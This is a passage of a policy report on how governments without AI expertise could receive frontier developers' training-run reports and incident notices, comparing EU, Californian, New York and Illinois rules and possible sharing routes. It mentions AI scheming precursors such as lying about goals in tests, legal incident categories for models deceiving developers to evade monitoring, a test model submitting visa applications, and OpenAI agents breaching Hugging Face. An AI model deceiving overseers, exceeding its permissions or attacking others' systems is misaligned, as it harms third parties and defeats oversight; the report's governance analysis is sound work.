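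Thurnherr classes a model's test results as "High Trust" before the model's release and moves the same results to the "Gray Area" afterward. Before release, they could help a competitor, and the company might stop cooperating with an institute that passed them on. These risks are lower after release.

Thurnherr does not classify dates or compute. Belfield's account suggests that companies would call exact figures for either proprietary, and a single "yes" on the tests is enough for "High Trust", however much the reader would benefit. Applied literally, the tests would keep much of a training report even from the Canadian and Japanese institutes. Thurnherr would probably not go that far. He acknowledges that his categories need splitting, and that institutes might be able to share a less detailed report of a cyber incident when they could not share the full one. They might likewise be able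 to share a less exact compute figure, since "more than 10^26 FLOP" reveals much less than "3.1 × 10^26".

Compute figures are also kept secret mainly for commercial reasons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider a harder case, cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. They judge that developing ways to confirm how much compute a run used would probably not advance frontier capabilities.

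A state with no institute is outside the network that Thurnherr describes. It can still download some of the "No Brainers", such as Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, but it would not learn from anything in that class that a particular training run was coming. Thurnherr's worry about the companies' goodwill applies even more to such a state, because a developer whose report appeared in a foreign newspaper might send its own government less the next time.

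### Reports by date and reports by warning sign

Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, designed a training report for a government that could not foresee new capabilities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their proposal, which draws on interviews with officials, researchers and staff at AI companies. Companies would report voluntarily on their largest or most general models. Each report would give the model's test results, the FLOP used, the training time, the number and type of chips, and the location and provider of the computing power. The company would send a first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after release.

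The British team would consist of a policy manager and two subject-matter experts. That is a small team, but a poor country could struggle to hire even the two experts. Only a few trusted people would see the unredacted reports, and a protocol agreed with the companies would govern what they could pass on. Mulani and Whittlestone also noted that a company might run fewer safety tests if it had to report the bad results, so they suggested that the government give assurances about how it would use the information, perhaps with some protection from legal liability.

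They warned that early access to a finished model could not replace these reports, but Britain ended up with only the access. A report arrives earlier than access does, and it can include the results of tests the government can't run and facts nobody could discover by using the model.

Pistillo and Stix propose tying reports to what the model can do. They break a dangerous capability into precursors, the simpler skills that it requires. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to be able to pick locks, which requires being able to hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix arrange these precursors in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

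The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the mildest zone, the system can reason about itself and about the existence of oversight. Further along, it can reason that it needs to undermine that oversight. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its goals in tests, even under strong supervision. Companies would report each precursor as soon as they found it in their own tests.

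Zones could suit a ministry without specialists, because officials could write instructions for each zone in advance and follow them when a notice came, much as they do with storm warnings. But companies would first have to agree on the zones, and Pistillo and Stix found that the companies' existing thresholds differed. Tests can also miss a precursor.

Their security rule is a bigger problem for a government with limited capacity. Information would get more protection with each zone, up to formal classification if necessary, and institutes would send warnings only to institutes that could protect them. A government with weak security, if it were included at all, would be told about the harmless precursors but would stop receiving warnings as the model approached the red line. A tearline would solve much of this, because the instruction a ministry needs (such as "patch your mail servers by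 Friday") is seldom secret.

The GovAI report arrives on schedule whether or not there is anything to worry about, so after several uneventful reports an official may stop reading them. The best arrangement is probably to send the basic facts on fixed dates and an extra message whenever a test reaches a warning level.

### An invented run in three versions

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 chips from 1 March to 29 May, using 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and drawing 150 megawatts (MW) of power. The company and every entry in the table are fictional, but the figures are consistent with one another. The rows follow Belfield's list, plus one on what the model can access and whom to call.

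| Item | Home government only | Receiving government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Ends in late May | First half of the year |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips of a named type | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Data | Full list of sources and filters | Much computer code, no biological sequence data | Text, code and images |
| Expected capability | Forecast score on each test | Probably able to find unknown flaws in common software | Stricter safeguards than for the last model |
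| Monitoring | Schedule, tests and the score that would stop the run | Tests every two weeks, with a warning within a day if the company stops the run | Regular tests during training |
| Site | Address, owner, gas supply, 150 MW | Country and owner | Country |
| Security | Level 3 of 5, with known weaknesses | Meets the company's commitments | Meets the company's commitments |
| Testers | Names, budgets and methods, eight weeks from 1 June | Names, results due in late July | Names |
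| Reach and contact | Full network rules, engineers' names | Model can reach approved websites only, 24-hour telephone number | Email address |

The receiving government does not get the start date, because the finishing date sets its deadline. It does not get the number of chips either, because a rival that knew that number, the exact dates and the total FLOP could work out how much useful computation the company gets from each chip, which engineers spend years trying to improve. Rounding the compute figure as well protects the company if somebody guesses the number of chips from a satellite photograph.

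The ministry loses almost nothing without the list of datasets and the forecast scores, since it could not interpret them. The score that would stop the run means little to anyone who doesn't know the test. The address and the security weaknesses would help an attacker, and the list of approved websites would show where to plant instructions for the model. The testers' methods are also removed, because a technique that draws out a model's dangerous skills in a laboratory can also work elsewhere. If the cluster were on the receiving government's territory, that government's version should include the address and the power demand.

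The line about software flaws is the most dangerous one left in the middle version. Thurnherr notes that a forecast of specific misuse could give criminals a reason to seek access to the model. But the line should stay, because without it the ministry would have no reason to act on the notice.

The public version leaves it out, along with the month the run ends and the narrower compute range, which would help rivals time and price their own models. It also leaves out the owner, because somebody who knew both the country and the owner could often identify the site. The promise of a warning is private because news of a halted run could move share prices, and the telephone number is private to keep the line free. Belfield might well publish more, since schools and job centres also have to prepare for new models.

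How much to put in the middle version depends on how many governments will get it. Imagine that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With 50 recipients the chance of at least one leak is about 40%, and with 190 it is about 85%:

1 − 0.99^190 ≈ 0.85

The 1% is a guess, and real leaks are not independent, because a spy would target the weakest ministry. Still, a company sending the middle version to dozens of governments should assume its rivals will read it before long.

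In that case, publishing the middle version would be simpler for some lines. But the finishing date and the expected hacking skills are sensitive for only a few months, and the company would rather risk a leak in April than publish them in February.

### Rounding, delay and aggregation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers for figures of different precision for different regulators. Its *Model Documentation Form* has developers record training compute to at least two significant figures for the EU's AI Office, but only to the nearest power of ten for national authorities. The AI Office can also ask for the length of the run in days, while national authorities get one of four ranges. For the invented run, a national authority would receive "10^26 FLOP" and "1–3 months".

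Rounding one figure hides little if a related figure is reported precisely. Under the same form, national authorities can obtain the energy used in training to at least two significant figures. The invented run, drawing 150 MW for 90 days, would use about 320,000 megawatt-hours. From that, an engineer who knew the efficiency of current chips could probably estimate the compute to within a factor of two or three. The rounding would therefore hide the compute figure mainly from officials who can't do the calculation, although the form's confidentiality rules add some protection.

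Rounding also makes change harder to see. At the recent pace of growth, the entry for the largest runs could stay at 10^26 to 10^27 for well over a year. Rounding also weakens Belfield's consistency check, because many more combinations of figures fit together when each is vague. The sender should at least fix the rounding rule in advance, so that it can't choose a vaguer figure whenever the exact one is embarrassing. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors whose resolution is set in advance.

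A company can delay sharing information that a government wants for planning. Once a model is on sale, its compute, energy use and training dates are worth much less to rivals, and a ministry studying trends can wait six months for them. The company in the example could send the exact figures in December. But a delayed warning is useless. If a model might find software flaws in May, a notice sent in December could only help explain what had already gone wrong.

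Aggregation means combining several runs in one statement, such as "three companies expect to finish runs above 10^26 FLOP between April and August". Pistillo and Stix mention a European rule for financial markets that lets officials disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify the firms. Aggregation hides less in AI, because few companies train frontier models, while a financial market may have thousands of firms. If three companies used 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total and one of them used 3.1 × 10^26, that company can work out that its two rivals used 5.9 × 10^26 between them. If it had only one rival, it would know that rival's exact figure. Kolt and colleagues see a similar weakness in anonymous reports, because a reader may recognise the developer from the tests it ran. They would give the names to governments with good security.

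For a receiving government, the main drawback of aggregation is lost time. It would not know which company to call, and it would have to keep its extra staff on duty from April to August. With the middle version of the report, it would have known to be ready in late May.

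## What must developers report today, and can the reports lawfully cross borders?

The reporting laws now in force mostly apply when a company releases a model or when a model causes serious harm. Only the European Union requires developers to give notice based on how much compute a model will take to train, and that notice goes to the European Commission in confidence. A government with no such law has to rely on what officials elsewhere are allowed to share and what developers volunteer or must publish by law.

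### Two weeks' notice in Brussels

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it usually learns early that the model will cross the threshold. The company in the invented example, whose run starts on 1 March, would have to notify the Commission by mid-March at the latest, and probably sooner.

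The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, which takes an estimate of compute but no forecast of what the model will be able to do. The developer can add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The duty to notify also depends on the European market, so a company that never meant to offer its model in the EU probably wouldn't have to send a notice.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation on training and testing and to hand it over when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks, so officials have to know what to ask for. Under Article 55, developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

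The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the AI Act requires without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The developer also gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by about the time of release. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

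### California, New York and Illinois

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

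The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the model for the other two. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not require developers to disclose the training compute, the dates of the training run or the location of the cluster.

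A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. The nearest thing to a training report is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company sends this summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summary could cover an unreleased model, and perhaps one still in training if staff were already using it.

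Developers must also report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning broadly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
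- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois define incidents the same way but allow 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. All three states require a report to an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the three laws limits "appropriate" to American authorities. If the danger were in Nairobi, a Kenyan agency might well be the appropriate one, though a developer could argue that telling the San Francisco police was enough.

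New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the registration portal is open and that a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust), will run the scheme. The statement identifies a company capable of a frontier training run but doesn't show whether one is under way. DIGIT could conceivably ask for more, because the law lets it prescribe the form and make rules.

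Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the same year their published frameworks become compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, no state had required such audits before. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

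The California and New York laws carry small fines for an industry this large. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations, while a 3% EU fine on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. The two state laws may also be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

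### The federal rule that went furthest

The United States once had a federal rule much closer to a training report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report to the government any ongoing or planned training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, how they secured it, who held the finished parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

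The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, the capacity of about 320,000 A100 chips. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

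The order would not have helped foreign governments directly. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Still, the US government would have known about each large training run in advance and could have chosen to warn others.

The current federal position is less clear. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a binding mechanism, announced on 9 October 2026, that requires all AI companies to explain safety incidents to federal agencies without delay and help repair the damage. An Anthropic test model prompted this requirement by submitting 20 visa applications to the State Department. However, according to a summary of an article from late November by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the administration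 largely favours voluntary safeguards, and bills in Congress that would require incident reports and audits have yet to become law.

The two accounts are compatible if the White House has made a forceful demand without a statute behind it. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so its use of the word "binding" is weak evidence that the demand is legally binding, and it also reports that the administration has not specified any penalties. Companies may well comply anyway, since few would want to defy the White House after an incident. But a foreign government should not treat the demand as law until an official text names the legal authority for it. Even by AiSeek's account, the demand covers incidents, not training runs. The most useful part for foreigners is the instruction to work with the operators of affected systems, if that includes systems abroad.

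### Australia's plan and the rules side by side

Australia, whose Medicare portal was breached, intends to write its own law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six duties that the government announced on 10 November. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The announcement included no draft law, start date or compute threshold, and no definition of "incident" or "rapidly". The government also did not say whether it could use a company's report against that company in court.

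The approach matters to other countries because it requires developers to report directly to a government as a condition of doing business in its country, so no foreign official has to decide whether to share the information.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very compute-intensive systems to submit their risk management results to the country's science ministry. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government before launching public services that could sway opinion, regardless of how much compute they used.

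| Regime | Who must report | What triggers a report | What is reported, and to whom | How fast | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models for the EU market | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a serious incident | Notice and incident reports to the Commission, documentation on request | Two weeks for the notice, 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | Yes, the notice can come before or during a run |
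| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Release, internal use or a critical safety incident | Transparency report to the public, risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | At release, every three months, and 15 days for incidents | Only through internal use and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, plus registration | Same kinds of report, with DIGIT as the recipient | Same, but 72 hours for incidents | Same, since registration does not describe runs |
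| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, plus registration, and a yearly audit from 2028 | Same kinds of report, with the state emergency agency and, for incidents, the attorney general as recipients | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| US federal demand, October 2026, legal force unclear | All AI companies | A safety incident | An explanation to federal agencies | Without delay | Only incidents |
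| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters | Planned or ongoing training, or possession of a cluster | Plans, security, test results and cluster details to the federal government | Quarterly, under a rule never finalised | Yes |
| Australia, proposal only | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | An incident, not yet defined | Notice to the Australian government | "Rapidly" | Security duties would, but the scope of reporting is undecided |

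### Passing a report to another government

Of these laws, the EU's has the clearest provision for sharing information with foreign governments. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep information confidential. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists what this should protect, including trade secrets and national security. But paragraph 5 of the article lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, if the exchange is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

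None of the conditions requires expertise. A state with no AI specialists could qualify if it could keep the information confidential, and it would not have to offer comparable information in return. However, the recipient must be a regulatory authority. A telecoms regulator responsible for AI would probably count, but an AI safety institute that only tests models might not.

The Act does not define "adequate", but the rest of Article 78 is a reasonable guide, because it describes how European officials themselves must behave. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with effective cybersecurity measures and must delete it when they no longer need it. A low-capacity state would probably have to guarantee at least the following:

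- one named authority receives the information, and a short list of officials may read it;
- the law punishes leaks and keeps the information out of reach of public-records requests;
- the authority can store the information securely and will delete it by an agreed date;
- the authority will not pass it to other ministries, state-owned companies or third countries without permission.

The second guarantee may need legislation. India's Right to Information Act already exempts information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, but officials can still release it if they decide the public interest outweighs the harm. European negotiators would probably want to know how often that happens. The last guarantee could be harder to give for a state whose security services are used to seeing any information they want.

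These requirements are hard for a small government to meet, though less so if it wants only a one-page notice rather than the full technical documentation. A multilateral arrangement would also help, because several countries could share one secure office and one set of lawyers.

Even when all the conditions are met, a foreign regulator has no right to receive information. The Commission "may" exchange it, and a cautious official has good reasons to refuse. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator, although only publication makes a company's information available to everyone. The criticism is weaker for foreign regulators, because the fifth paragraph does treat confidential exchange separately. But it points to a real danger that officials will cite trade secrets as a reason to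 share information with nobody.

A warning may not require an arrangement. Article 78(4) preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore probably tell any government to patch its mail servers immediately, provided the message revealed no company's secrets.

The American state laws are narrower, with one possible exception. California's officials may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Illinois has an almost identical list. Neither list includes foreign governments, and since a state agency generally has only the powers that a statute gives it, the omission works much like a ban. Under both laws, officials must also "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security before sending a report even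 to a listed recipient. California's law does not include the confidential summaries about internal use among the documents officials may transmit. A foreign embassy could not obtain the reports or summaries through a public-records request, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws.

New York is the possible exception. DIGIT may send incident reports and the summaries about internal use to "other governmental entities". The law does not define that term, which in ordinary English includes the government of Ghana. A court might decide that the legislature meant only American bodies, but the clause requires DIGIT to weigh the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, all of which could favour telling an affected country. DIGIT is also part of a financial regulator that supervises the New York branches of foreign banks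 and so is used to dealing with regulators abroad. A government that wanted to test the American route should start with New York.

California and Illinois can also send incident reports to the federal government, which could then share them with other governments. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but a plain description of what a model had done to a foreign ministry's website would seldom contain any.

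None of these confidentiality clauses binds the developer. OpenAI could send its own California report to other governments unless a contract or an export control prevented it. Export controls can stop a company from offering a model abroad, as they did in June for Anthropic's European customers. They are much less likely to cover a short notice listing dates, safeguards and telephone numbers, which would normally contain no technical know-how. The main legal obstacle to sharing such a notice is usually that nobody has a duty to send it.

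### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part during a test of their hacking skills.

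The incident was a serious attack by OpenAI's agents on another American company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

California's position follows fairly naturally from the definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception of the developer, might have applied, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. Officials could reasonably doubt that either condition was met.

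New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would probably not have changed this, because both states use the same definition and the breach would not have met it. If New York's law had been in force and the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 July, compared with 4 August in California. The Medicare portal breach, which caused no known injuries, would probably not have qualified either. A government that copies these laws should examine the definition more closely than the deadline.

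The EU's rules covered more but did little for anyone outside the EU. Article 78 protected the confidential details of OpenAI's notice. GovAI adds that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. A ministry in Kenya or Peru that had downloaded a model from Hugging Face would have wanted to know whether its files were safe. Its best source was Hugging Face's announcement, published four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

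GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would close the gap the breach exposed, but the first reports would still go to the same regulators. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, many governments will probably want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. SB 53 currently gives California no express power to forward a report about serious harm in another country to that country.

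### What anybody can read

A government outside all these regimes can still use what the laws require developers to publish. It needs someone who knows where to find the documents, but it doesn't need a treaty or secure storage. US disclosures include large developers' safety frameworks and the transparency report that accompanies each new model. In the EU, Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Companies that follow the code of practice may also publish shortened versions of their risk reports.

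For the invented run, these documents would replace parts of the middle version in the earlier table. A ministry would learn roughly what data the company had used, how the model did in its risk assessments and whether outsiders had tested it. The EU's list would confirm that the model was in the systemic-risk class but would not normally show how far it had passed 10^25 FLOP. The ministry would not learn the site, the approved websites or the emergency telephone number. New York will publish the names of registered developers without their contact details, and the contact mechanism that developers must publish could be an ordinary web form.

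The larger problem is that a developer can wait until the day of release to publish its transparency report. The ministry would then get no advance notice, and attackers could read the report at the same time. The frameworks are published earlier, but they describe how a company handles risk in general and don't include details such as a training run ending in late May.

Developers may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. The permitted grounds do not include other countries' security. Developers must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years, which helps only American investigators.

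Publication under these laws is still better than a voluntary blog post, because all three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A foreign official who relies on a published framework therefore benefits somewhat from the threat of an American fine, without having to enforce anything. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits should add a second opinion.

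The states will also produce yearly summaries of the incidents developers report, with the companies' names removed. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. The summaries go to state politicians and will presumably become public. They could help a foreign government learn what kinds of failure to expect, but an incident in California's January 2027 summary might be almost a year old by then, and the summary need not include the Hugging Face breach.

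## By what routes could the information travel?

A government with no reporting law of its own has no right to a developer's training report, so somebody has to choose to send or publish it. Five routes are plausible. The developer can publish the report or send it directly to the government. A regulator that already holds the report can pass it to a regulator in another country. A network of AI safety institutes could share it among its members, or an international body could collect reports from many developers and send out summaries.

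Suppose the company in the invented example is based in California and has written the middle version of its training report, the one meant for receiving governments. The reader is an official at a cybersecurity agency in Ghana, which is not in the network of institutes. She mainly needs to know that training ends in late May and that the model will probably be able to find unknown flaws in common software.

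### Publication to everyone

If the company publishes the report on its website, the official can read it the same day. She needs no agreement with anyone, and the report can't leak because it is already public. But the company's lawyers and security staff would edit it first, and they would have good reason to cut both facts, because rivals and criminals would read them too.

The Hiroshima Process reporting framework is the main international venue for company reports. The G7 group of rich democracies began the process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes the reports in full.

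According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not edit the answers or check whether they are true. The OECD can ask for supporting information that it won't publish, and it can delist a company for inaccurate answers, which is a mild penalty in a voluntary scheme. It also tells companies to leave out confidential information and makes them responsible for anything they disclose, even by accident. Under those rules, the company would probably have to remove the facts the Ghanaian official needs.

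The framework asks about an organisation's general practices, so a company can apparently complete it without describing any particular training run. In its 2025 report, Anthropic answered a question about training data by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. For copyright, it also referred them to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a technical document about a model it had already released. An official who followed the links could learn something about how Anthropic had trained that model, but would not get notice of the next one.

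The reports can also appear late. The OECD's list dates 31 reports to 2 October 2026, including those from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, although it assigns Anthropic's to the second quarter of the year. On that timetable, a report about the invented run would have appeared four months after training ended. The same batch includes reports from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and from a preparatory school in South Korea. This variety is partly deliberate, because the OECD (2026) redesigned the framework in May to attract smaller organisations and those that only use AI. Brookings, an American think tank, found that the framework's openness to different participants made reports harder to compare and left their purpose and audience unclear.

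The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is more useful to a newcomer. Thirty countries, including Brazil, Chile and China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition (2025), as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. But the report summarises existing research, so any fact it gives about an individual training run has already been published or estimated. The full report also comes out only about once a year. It could help the official understand a notice about a training run, but it would not replace one.

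### Notice direct from the company

A direct message is the fastest private route. The company's security team drafts it, its lawyers edit it, and someone sends it to the government in Accra, perhaps within a day.

The company can refuse for any reason, because the Seoul commitments let it decide which foreign governments count as trusted actors. Its home government can also object, as the White House did when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos. Even the Ghanaian agency might refuse if the company demanded a promise of secrecy that Ghana's public-records law did not allow the agency to keep.

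If the two sides had signed a confidentiality agreement, the agency could be liable for damages from a leak. But a lawsuit against a foreign government would be slow, and the company would struggle to prove how much money it had lost because a rival learned a date. The company's practical remedy would be to stop sending reports. That would punish every official in the agency for one person's mistake, and if the company became more cautious in general, it might punish officials in neighbouring countries too.

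Competition law should be less of an obstacle than a company's lawyers might fear. Belfield argues that companies can give commercially sensitive information to governments without raising antitrust concerns. Private exchanges among competitors are riskier, though companies can reduce the risk by sharing only what is necessary or by using a third party. This difference affects who could forward the notice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes an agreement under which the Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, shares information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum plans to extend the agreement to companies outside its membership and to build further channels, including with government. It could reasonably forward a warning about software flaws, but it would be a poor channel for a training run's finishing date because its members are the competitors with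 the most interest in that date.

The largest drawback of direct notice is that the company chooses the recipients. It will think first of its home government, then of countries with many customers, strong regulators or agencies it already knows. Even in Europe, only Germany's cybersecurity agency confirmed early talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Ghana would be low on most companies' lists. A willing company would still need an up-to-date emergency contact for each government, or its message could sit in a public inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

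### From one regulator to another

Under an agreement between two regulators, the company reports once to the regulator that has power over it, and that regulator decides what to pass on to the other. In the EU, for example, the company would notify the Commission that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office would remove any details a Ghanaian regulator did not need and send it the rest under a confidentiality arrangement.

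However, the AI Office can only pass on what it has, and the notice doesn't have to include when training will end or what the model will be able to do. The AI Office could ask the company for more documentation, but it would have to consider Ghana's needs while there was still time to act.

The Commission can refuse to share the information, and the company can argue that it is a trade secret. Responsibility for a leak would be clearer than under a private deal. Ghana would have to punish an official who broke the arrangement, and the company could claim damages from the EU if the Commission had shared its secrets unlawfully. The risk of paying damages gives European officials a reason to share less.

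The institutes that test models have also made bilateral agreements. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), reports that the American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to work closely together, and that Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France. These countries all had something to trade, such as staff or research. Ghana would have no comparable information to offer in return for what it requested.

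The United States and China would also need about 380 bilateral agreements in total to cover every other UN member. Most would probably never get written, because small countries' requests would compete with large countries' requests for the time of the same few lawyers.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In 2024, American researchers proposed a quicker way to handle warnings, called coordinated disclosure. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before telling the public. Under the proposal, people would report dangerous capabilities of AI models in a similar way.

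In this process, a "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous and reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes them to "defenders", mainly government agencies that can investigate and respond. Under the proposal, Congress would appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, and the president or Congress would assign agencies to lead on particular risks. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

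In the invented example, a test in April might show that the partly trained model can break into a widely used mail server. The company would tell the coordinator, which would alert the agency that protects American infrastructure. That agency could work with the software's maker on a repair. The official in Ghana needs to hear about it too, because her ministries run the same mail server, but the proposal is for a domestic American system. It leaves several questions open for everyone else:

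- Can a foreign agency be a defender, and who decides which ones qualify?
- If the developer is American, the software's maker is German and the exposed servers are in Ghana, which country coordinates?
- Should foreign defenders hear when American agencies do, or only once a repair is ready?
- What happens if the home government wants to keep the flaw secret so that its own spies can use it?

The last question is the hardest, because the coordinator would belong to a government with its own intelligence agencies. Existing cybersecurity channels offer a partial answer to the others. National computer emergency response teams, such as India's CERT-In, already exchange warnings about software flaws, and they could tell ministries to patch a mail server without explaining that an AI model had found the flaw.

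Experts the researchers interviewed also said that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions may lead cautious companies to flood the coordinator with trivial reports while others report nothing. The proposal built on a federal reporting duty that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so its mandatory half would now need a new law.

### The network of institutes

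The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Kenya is the only African member. India is not a member, although the network planned a meeting at the AI summit India hosted in 2026.

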